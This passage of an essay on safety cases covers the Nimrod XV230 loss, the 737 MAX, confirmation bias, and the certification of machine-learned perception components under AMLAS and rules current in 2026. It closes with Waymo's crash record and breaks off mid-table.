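On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and the aircraft exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot air duct in a compartment beside one of the tanks. Pipes there reached about 400 degrees, and the compartment had no system for putting out fires.

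Three decisions over twenty years created this danger. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. Its successor, British Aerospace, extended the hot air system in about 1979 and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Nimrod had a safety case, which was the best chance to notice the combined effect of these changes. According to a passage of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

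BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how each handled the fatal hazard.

BAE Systems listed the hazard as H73 but left it "Open" and "Unclassified". It had left 40% of the hazards on its list "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", yet at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on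 a warm afternoon. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

The developers had recorded this danger, H73, but not dealt with it, although the review says that the safety case "missed the key dangers". In the terms of Assurance 2.0, H73 was an unresolved defeater. Requiring people to respond to every defeater does not ensure that they respond well. The framework's software would have flagged H73 in 2004, but would have stopped flagging it once the ministry's team entered "Tolerable".

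The approval also looked better supported than it was because three organisations had endorsed it. The ministry relied on BAE Systems to have done the analysis and on QinetiQ to have checked it. An adviser who hasn't read the reports adds no further evidence, and may do harm by making the original analysis look stronger.

Haddon-Cave attributes all this carelessness to almost everyone involved assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. This argument from past operation works only if future use resembles past use. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about half as old as the aircraft, the RAF had been flying the fleet much harder since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were ageing while their retirement was repeatedly postponed. Most of the thirty-year record therefore came from when the aircraft were younger and flown less hard.

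The safety record was also worse than people remembered. Nimrods had leaked fuel through the 1970s and 1980s, and staff had come to regard leaks as normal. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a hot air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thinks people should have taken this as a warning. Those who had started from the claim that the aircraft was safe seem to have treated the rupture as one more incident it had survived.

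Nobody involved the engineers and crew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. They might have mentioned the leaks. Haddon-Cave lists this lack of involvement among a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Others are excessive length, audits that check the process rather than the substance, and a focus on arguing that an aircraft is safe instead of asking why it might not be. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

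Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, although critics sometimes cite the review as a verdict against them. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, which is a fair report of what he said about "paper safety". But he also calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted them shorter, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

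### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The aircraft's certification did not depend on a safety case of the British kind. Flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Rushby noted that the software met its requirements, which leaves the question of why assessors accepted those requirements.

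Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the failed sensor, which set off several other alarms at the same time on the accident flights. A committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. As with H73, the decisive doubt already existed inside the organisation, but Boeing did not pass it on to the Federal Aviation Administration, so this time the regulator could not judge it.

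### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson criticizes safety cases for confirmation bias, because their writers collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe, and an engineer assigned to write one will usually find some reasons to call the system safe.

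Leveson began studying safety cases while advising the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In a mailing-list discussion about a *New York Times* article, Leveson (2014) recalled that many people were then proposing safety cases as the solution to everything. She read all she could find about them and wrote her paper to argue against a regulatory regime based on them, with confirmation bias as her first argument. Hawkins observes that the problems she identifies resemble those Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case.

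The Nimrod fits her argument in some ways, because the belief that it was safe came before the paperwork. But the search for evidence did turn up H73, so a one-sided search wasn't the main problem. Confirmation bias may explain why "Tolerable" seemed a reasonable rating, but much of the failure looks more like ordinary neglect: the work was rushed, reports went unread, QinetiQ didn't open the file, and a supplier hid how much remained to be done.

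In the same discussion, Leveson said that people who must follow a specific process are not subject to confirmation bias. This seems too strong. A process can require an engineer to consider each hazard, but she must still judge how severe it is and how quickly a pilot would react, and the 737 MAX shows how those judgements can go wrong. Another participant on the list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic difference between assessors who work with safety cases and those in civil aerospace, and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to both groups. He was more worried about weak rules, such as the provision in IEC 61508 for accepting old software as "proven in use".

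Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that bias is a risk. Habli and colleagues call it a credible criticism, but reject the complaint that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, reporting research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

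The usual response is to have someone look for flaws in the safety case. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* attributes the rigour with which British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases to this need, and criticises Leveson for neglecting the regulator's role. Rushby and Bloomfield's standard of indefeasibility requires developers and reviewers to search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong, themselves.

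Some evidence suggests that looking for reasons against a belief helps, though little of it comes from safety cases. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave people studies about whether the death penalty deters crime. People told to be fair and unbiased still favoured the studies they agreed with, but asking people to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had reached the opposite result reduced the bias. In engineering, the bug hunters were in effect searching for defeaters to claims of correctness, and they found faults that the developers had not. CompCert's developers responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. In the interviews by Diemert and colleagues, one organisation's first systematic search for defeaters also found problems that its earlier safety cases had missed.

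But the bug hunters were outsiders with new tools, and some of them wanted to publish their findings. A company's own staff have less reason to look for a serious defect a month before delivery. Haddon-Cave's proposal to involve maintenance crews may be the more practical remedy, because the crews are the ones who notice fuel leaks.

### Failures without a denominator

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who helped regulate the North Sea industry after Piper Alpha, replied that she gave no source and that the published North Sea figures did not support her. He conceded that supporters have trouble showing that safety cases reduce accidents, since major accidents are rare, many other things affect them, and nobody can count the disasters a safety case prevented. The best study he could cite was a 2003 literature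 review by the Vectra Group for the British regulator. It found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, partly because some had never before examined their operations so systematically.

Accident investigations can't fill this gap, however thorough they are. Haddon-Cave spent nearly two years investigating the Nimrod because it exploded. If another aircraft had an equally careless safety case but retired without incident, nobody has written a report about it. A report is also unlikely to exist about an engineer who noticed a hot duct next to a fuel pipe while filling in a hazard log and had it moved.

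Suppose investigators look into ten accidents and find that the safety case was careless in every one. How strongly this suggests that carelessness is dangerous depends on how common careless safety cases are, which the ten accident reports don't show. If only a tenth of all safety cases are careless, the evidence is overwhelming. But if nine-tenths are, all ten would be careless about one time in three even if carelessness made no difference.

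The compiler study avoided this problem because Yang and colleagues gave every compiler the same kind of test and reported the one that passed. A regulator could do something similar by drawing fifty safety cases at random from those it has accepted. It could pay people with no stake in them to look for a serious hazard that each case leaves open or wrongly dismisses, then publish the number of cases in which they found no such hazard.

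## Certifying learned components: rules, methods and the evidence they ask for

Outsiders can search a conventional safety case for missed hazards because they can read the requirements and code that people wrote for the system. They have less to go on when the system includes a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A learned component is usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on labelled examples and adjusts the weights until most of its answers match the labels. Engineers can read the weights afterwards, but they can't tell from them what the network will do with a new input, such as a photograph.

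### How each link in the conventional chain weakens

Under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, developers write requirements, then trace each one to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. Code that no test has run may mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing or that the code shouldn't be there. If the infusion pump's software contained the line that halves the processor's speed on a low battery, tests on mains power would never run that line, and the coverage report would show that it was untested.

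In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) at Airbus and the University of Toulouse considered what happens to these links when a component learns to detect runways. Nobody can write down every way a runway might look in different weather and light through an imperfect camera, so developers collect millions of images, "betting" that the data will fill in what the requirements leave out. They still have to describe the operational domain (the conditions in which the detector is supposed to work) and show that the images represent it.

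Neural networks cause only part of this gap. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulties that a particular technique adds. Someone who wrote a runway detector by hand would also lack a complete description of runways. People choose machine learning largely for tasks they can't specify, so it tends to be used where the first link was already weak.

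The technique undermines traceability more directly. No single weight implements a requirement, so developers can't show that each weight has a purpose. Vidot and colleagues hope that methods for explaining a network's outputs can restore some confidence. They identify designers, authorities, pilots and accident investigators as groups that might need explanations. These explanations would have to be very different, because a pilot may have only seconds to decide, while an investigator has months.

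Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a network but provides little evidence about its behaviour. The code that runs the network is mostly a short loop that multiplies, adds and sets negative results to zero, and a single photograph can exercise nearly all of it. Testers could instead record which of the network's units are active, but 1,000 units that can each be on or off have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to test. A coverage report also can't reveal that a network never learned what runways look like under snow, because the network has no unused snow code equivalent to the pump's low-battery line.

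Inputs can also change after training. If a city fills with electric scooters, or a supplier changes the camera lens, the training images no longer represent what the component receives. Conventional software can fail in new surroundings too, but engineers can often work out from its design which changes matter, whereas with a network they mostly have to test. Even tiny changes can matter, such as stickers on stop signs, an example given in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*. The concern extends beyond transport. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, lists data-driven behaviour among its assurance challenges.

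Vidot and colleagues did not expect the underlying aviation regulation to change, at least for networks that stop learning before they enter service. Such a network would still have to perform its intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions, but developers need new grounds for believing that it will.

### Three thousand images without a miss

Suppose a carmaker trains a network to find pedestrians so that the car can brake for them. Testers run it on 3,000 independent images, each containing a pedestrian, and it misses none. By the failure-free test rule, this result supports a miss rate below 3.0/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Besides the arithmetic, this conclusion depends on at least eight judgements made by different people.

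| Assumption | How it could be false | Who has to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The images are independent | They are frames from 100 short videos | The statistician who designs the test |
| They resemble what the car will meet | The team took them all in summer | Engineers who know where customers drive |
| The labels are right | The labeller and the network both overlook a man in dark clothes | The labellers and whoever audits them |
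| "Pedestrian" and "miss" mean the right things | The network finds a child, but only two metres from the car | Safety engineers who know what the brakes need |
| The developers did not use the images | They tried twenty versions and reported the best | A test manager outside the development team |
| The tested network is the one in the car | The car's chip stores the weights less precisely | The engineers who install it |
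| Streets will not change much | Electric scooters become common | Staff who monitor the cars after sale |
| A miss rate of 0.1% is acceptable | Most of the misses are children | Safety managers and the regulator |

Some of these can change the result greatly. If the frames within each video are nearly identical, the testers have only about 100 independent images, which support a limit no lower than 3%. If twenty versions of the network each miss 0.1% of pedestrians, and they pass or fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes on all 3,000 images.

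The claim can also be true and still offer poor protection. Suppose one pedestrian in 3,000 uses a wheelchair, and the network misses all of them but detects everyone else. Its miss rate is 0.03%, well below the limit, and it has a 37% chance of passing the test. The test also didn't measure false alarms, because every image contained a pedestrian. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would get a perfect score, but it would make the car brake on an empty motorway. Rueß and Burton point out that braking wrongly can also cause severe harm.

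A car takes many pictures of each pedestrian, but whatever hid the pedestrian in the first picture, such as a dark coat or a parked van, is probably still there in the next four. One miss therefore matters more than a carmaker might claim, because it makes further misses more likely. The chance of five misses in a row at 0.1% each would be one in a thousand trillion only if the misses were independent.

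### AMLAS, stage by stage

In 2021, Hawkins, Habli and colleagues at York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for organising such judgements into a safety case. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a section of the argument, for which AMLAS supplies a template. The table applies the stages to the pedestrian detector.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
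|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The detector has the right safety requirements, given its role in the car | Hazard analysis of the whole car, and descriptions of the roads and of the brakes |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the network capture those requirements | Targets for misses, position errors and poor conditions, with the results of expert review |
| 3. Data | The images are good enough to develop and check the network | Written data requirements, a record of how the team met them, and checks of the images and labels |
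| 4. Learning | The trained network meets its targets on the developers' own test images | A log of design choices, and the internal test results |
| 5. Verification | It also meets them on images that the developers have not used | Independent test results and any proofs |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets its requirements inside the car, which can cope with its errors | Tests of the whole system, and a log of the network's erroneous behaviour |

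Stage 1 starts with the car because a miss is dangerous only in some circumstances. If a radar would also trigger the brakes, the network may not need to be as reliable. The engineers might conclude that the detector must find anyone on or near a crossing from 50 metres away.

In stage 2 they turn this into performance targets, such as the 0.1% miss rate, and robustness targets, such as meeting that rate at dusk or when a parked car hides the person's legs. Someone has to argue that a network that met these targets would satisfy the original requirement. De Millo and colleagues said no proof could remove this informal step, and it is harder here because the targets describe images while the requirement describes people in a street.

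In stage 3 the team checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divides them into one set for development, one for the developers' internal tests and one for verification. In stage 4 the developers record why they chose a particular kind of network and how they trained it. If the network fails a target, they may have to return to the data, or even to the requirements.

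The 3,000 images belong to stage 5, but most of the assumptions behind them belong to other stages: the labels and the choice of streets to stage 3, the definition of a miss to stage 2, and the car's chip to stage 6. A good verification result can therefore be worth very little if the other stages are weak. AMLAS makes this easier to see and gives reviewers a document to examine for each judgement. It doesn't set a pass mark, so the engineers and their assessors have to decide how much evidence is enough.

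Balance can also conflict with the statistics. To test whether the network recognises wheelchair users, the team might include 500 of them among the 3,000 test images. If the network misses none, the test supports a miss rate below 0.6% for wheelchair users, which is much stronger evidence than a single image could provide. But wheelchair users are then far more common in the test than on the street, so the result no longer supports the 0.1% limit for pedestrians in general.

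### Weighting the tests by expected use

One way to resolve this conflict is to measure each situation separately, then weight the results by how often it occurs. The frequencies make up an operational profile, a description of how people will use the system. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

> overall miss rate = sum of (share of use × miss rate in that situation)

The figures below are invented, and apply the same detector to two towns.

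| Situation | Miss rate | Share of use, southern town | Share of use, northern town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.02% | 80% | 80% |
| Rain | 0.1% | 12% | 12% |
| Ordinary night | 0.5% | 7.9% | 7% |
| Snow at night | 20% | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **0.09%** | **0.26%** |

The detector meets a 0.1% target in the south but fails it in the north with the same network. Snowy nights make up 1% of use in the northern town but about three-quarters of the misses. A modest error in the profile can therefore matter more than thousands of extra test images from clear days.

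In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply this idea on a much finer scale. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, each containing inputs similar enough that they should have the same label. They estimate how likely an input in real use is to fall in each cell and how often the network misclassifies inputs from that cell. Combining these estimates across the cells gives the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, and published their code.

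The result is easier to use in a safety argument than an ordinary accuracy score because it refers to actual use. Dong and colleagues connect it to the rest of the system with conventional hazard analysis and fault trees, and suggest basing the overall target on what people or existing systems achieve. But somebody has to estimate the profile, and although traffic counts and weather records can supply the share of snowy nights, nobody has comparable records for every arrangement of pixels. There are also far too many cells to check, so the assessor again has to trust a sample. The safety argument Dong and colleagues propose is therefore about whether assessors have carried out each step of the method rigorously.

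### What a proof of local robustness covers

A test shows what a network does with one image, and a proof can cover every image in a small region around it. The property is called local robustness. If *x₀* is a photograph, the theorem is:

> For every image *x*, if no pixel value in *x* differs from the value of the same pixel in *x₀* by more than *ε*, the network gives *x* the same label as *x₀*.

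The proof is simplest for a detector that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. Suppose the total for *x₀* is 2.0, the absolute values of the weights add up to 150, and *ε* is 0.01. Changing every pixel by up to *ε* lowers the total by at most 150 × 0.01, or 1.5, so the total stays at 0.5 or above and the detector still reports a pedestrian. A real network has many layers, and a verifier has to calculate such limits for each one in turn. Approximate limits can become too loose to prove anything, while exact methods, as Dong and colleagues note, do not scale well to large networks and inputs.

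A successful proof covers more cases than any test could. A one-megapixel colour image has three million pixel values. If each can move up or down by as much as two of its 256 levels, the theorem covers as many as 5³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, but they all look practically the same to a person. The theorem no longer applies if the pedestrian takes one step to the left, because many pixels then change by more than two levels, and it doesn't apply to a different pedestrian either.

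A robust network can still be wrong. If the network mistakes the pedestrian for a lamp post, a proof may show that it makes the same mistake throughout the region. A network that always answers "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust. Dong and colleagues therefore use a stricter property, astuteness, which also requires the label to be correct. As with the pump's controller, someone must also check that the proof describes the installed system, since a verifier may assume exact arithmetic while the car's chip rounds its results.

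A single wrong answer among those 5³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ images makes the theorem false, but it doesn't show how common wrong answers are. Dong and colleagues prefer to estimate the proportion of wrong answers. By the test rule, 10,000 random variations without an error would support a proportion below 0.03%. This estimate seems more useful than the theorem when the concern is random camera noise. If an attacker is searching for the one image that fools the network, a small proportion gives little assurance, and the full proof would be worth the effort.

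Vidot and colleagues describe another mathematical guarantee, the generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data in hand. If *r* is the error rate on all future images and *r̂* is the measured rate, the bound has the form:

> Pr( |*r* − *r̂*| ≤ *g* ) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *g* is the largest gap that the bound allows, and *δ* is the chance that unrepresentative images make the true gap larger. If developers finalised the network before the test, Hoeffding's inequality sets *g* to √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*)) for *n* images. With 3,000 images and *δ* at 0.05, *g* is about 2.5 percentage points. This is much weaker than the 0.1% from the test rule because it has to hold for any measured error rate, not only zero. If the developers measured *r̂* on the training images, the bound must also allow for how flexibly the network could fit them, which usually makes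 it weaker still. Both kinds of bound assume that future images come from the same source as the measured ones, so neither covers drift.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

An authority that receives this evidence needs rules to decide whether it is enough. Five sets of rules matter most here, and several are unfinished.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly requires |
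|---|---|---|
| European aviation regulator's AI proposals | Draft; responses to comments pending in September | A process, with measured results inside it |
| Joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | A process, with performance thresholds from the system's requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles | Published in 2024 | A process that ends in an argument |
| UL 4600, for autonomous products | In use; edition of 2023 | An argument, with measurements to check it in service |
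| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | In force, with these duties due in 2027 and 2028 | A process and its documents, with declared accuracy |

*Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is a special condition, an extra requirement for technology that the ordinary rules do not cover. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for general rules, which covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

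Under the first proposal, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would define the operational domain, ensure that their data represent it, choose measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. The network could not keep learning in operation, and developers would have to update it through a controlled process. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) also wants a clear link from this evidence to the aircraft's ordinary safety assessment, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

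Engineers would probably show compliance through the joint standard, much as they now use DO-178C. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the seventh draft, limits the first issue to networks that learn from labelled data before they enter service. It also excludes functions whose failure would be worse than "major" on aviation's scale, so a network could not be the only safeguard against a crash. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

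The presentation describes a deployed model as "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable error. These descriptions are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. A pedestrian detector with an error limit of 0.1% could then miss one person in a thousand and still count as correct. This is a defensible engineering convention, but a passenger wouldn't understand "correct" that way.

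ISO/PAS 8800 adapts existing road vehicle safety standards to AI. It covers requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring, and it requires an assurance argument that brings the results together. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be published faster than a full ISO standard. A carmaker could probably use much of an AMLAS case to meet ISO/PAS 8800, since the two cover similar topics.

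UL 4600 requires developers to argue in a safety case that the whole autonomous product is safe. It lists topics that the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but leaves the choice of technology to the developer. It also introduced safety performance indicators, which are measurements that developers attach to particular claims in the case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) quotes the standard's definition of these indicators and explains that a measurement beyond the threshold counts as a violation of the claim. The developer therefore agrees in advance on what would show, after launch, that a seemingly convincing argument was wrong.

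Under the EU AI Act, conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. These include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. For most stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the assessment is generally part of the product's existing approval.

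According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready first. Without them, providers would have had to decide for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy meant.

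The carmaker with the pedestrian detector wouldn't go through this procedure directly. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, and obliges EU lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. EASA's proposals are the aviation part of that work.

None of the five gives a general pass mark such as 0.1%. This is sensible because the right figure depends on what else in the car can prevent a collision. But it means a measured result can be judged only against a target that the developer has proposed and somebody has accepted. The rules do more to ensure that developers define their targets, data and operating conditions than to settle whether a network that meets those targets is safe enough.

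### Updating confidence while the system runs

All the rules in the table call for some monitoring after release, which raises the question of how a new observation should change confidence in the original argument. In 2020, Rushby left this question to future research. Herd and Heinemann offer one answer, using a network that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks.

Before release, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Subjective logic turns these counts into a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001 in the claim that the network performs as it should. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty because the test images might not be good enough.

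During a simulated drive, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Suppose this happens in two frames out of ten. The monitor's own opinion is then 8/12 belief that the indicator holds, 2/12 disbelief and 2/12 uncertainty. The update has two steps:

1. Add the new evidence to the old. If we ignore the extra uncertainty, belief barely changes, from 0.956 to 0.955, because ten frames count for little beside 2,440 cones.
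2. Apply a penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of a violation. If the penalty moves a full 2/12 of the belief, belief drops to about 0.80.

Without violations there is no penalty, so confidence rises slowly. In this example, belief would take roughly 7,600 clean frames to return to 0.95, though the extra uncertainty would speed up the recovery. Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayesian updating, which would stop after the first step, because they want a prompt response to danger. As a result, the evidence alone no longer justifies 0.80 as a degree of belief. The figure works better as an alarm, and they suggest using it to trigger human oversight or retraining if the drop persists.

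The monitor can also raise confidence without good reason. A frame with no cones counts as a success, so confidence in the detector would rise during an hour on a motorway without cones. If the network, which missed only about 4% of cones before release, began missing 40% in every frame, it would never violate the indicator, and confidence in its performance would keep rising. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning. They also assume that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful when a car sits in traffic beside the same cone, and they plan to relax this assumption.

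The largest obstacle to using the monitor outside a simulator is that it needs the cones' true positions. The simulator supplies them, but a real car would need another source, such as a laser scanner or people who label recordings later. If the scanner misses the same half-hidden cone as the camera, the monitor will wrongly record a success.

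## What the operating record of driverless cars adds

Driverless taxis already do the pedestrian detector's job on real streets, and US rules require their operators to report crashes. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, has the most public mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. The cars use learned components to recognise other road users, so this is probably the largest public record of such components doing a safety-critical job.

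### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The failure-free test rule, applied to miles instead of demands, gives 3.0/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

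A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would usually fail this test. It would average three deaths over that distance, so its chance of having none is only 5%. Even a fleet with an 80% lower death rate would fail almost half the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also consider fleets that have some deaths. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it must drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human rate, and 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance. These figures treat the human rate as fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

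Peter Bishop, the safety engineer who classified arguments with Bloomfield, replied to the RAND report in a mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016). He proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are so much more common that about a million miles of driving would be enough, and seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from being fatal.

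The shortcut works only if driverless crashes are fatal about as often as human ones, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in federal reports from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was also much smaller. A different mix may mean a higher or lower proportion of fatal crashes.

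### Crash rates over 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its own comparison of its cars with human drivers. It uses police-reported crashes and mileage for human drivers in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts only crashes that involved contact with its own car, whoever was at fault. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard method that treats the human rate as exactly known.

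| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are large, and chance is not a plausible explanation for them, but the intervals do not account for errors in the human benchmark. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate because Americans don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the last reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and does not adjust for the time of day.

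Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a crash can't injure a driver who isn't there. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the 82% figure for injury crashes, but it is less reassuring about the 95% figure for serious injuries, because a crash that would have badly hurt a driver may injure no one if the car is empty.

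Other organisations have found large reductions too. Jang reports that Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, put Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with recent human-driven cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on how an operator describes a crash. But these comparisons all use mileage supplied by operators, so they are not fully independent of Waymo or of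 one another.

None of them settles how the death rates compare. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths, and Waymo's three most serious crashes may include fatal ones. The company says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths meaningfully, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

The record is also an average over cities. Waymo's injury rate was fairly steady, ranging from 0.52 crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate varied more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo's rate was 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but only 65% lower in Los Angeles. Waymo's steady rate is some evidence that it would have a similar rate in a similar city. It is poor evidence about Minneapolis in January, because none of the five areas gets much snow.

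Waymo pools all its software releases as well, since splitting the miles would leave too few for each one. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, when the fleet was covering about 4 million a week. If a new release had ten times the previous rate of serious crashes and the whole fleet used it, there would still be nearly a one-in-five chance of no such crash in the first four weeks. People therefore need other reasons to trust a release before it goes on the road.

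### How Waymo decides that a release is safe enough

Waymo says that it relies on its Safety Framework and safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough to deploy, and that its crash record serves as a check afterwards. Under the framework, Waymo tests each candidate release against approval guidelines that cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the company operates the service. The safety case explains why meeting these guidelines is good enough, and its main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a similar sequence of review, approval and monitoring, in which staff check whether the cars in service meet the measures on which the approval relied.

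| Part of the decision | What Waymo can measure | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
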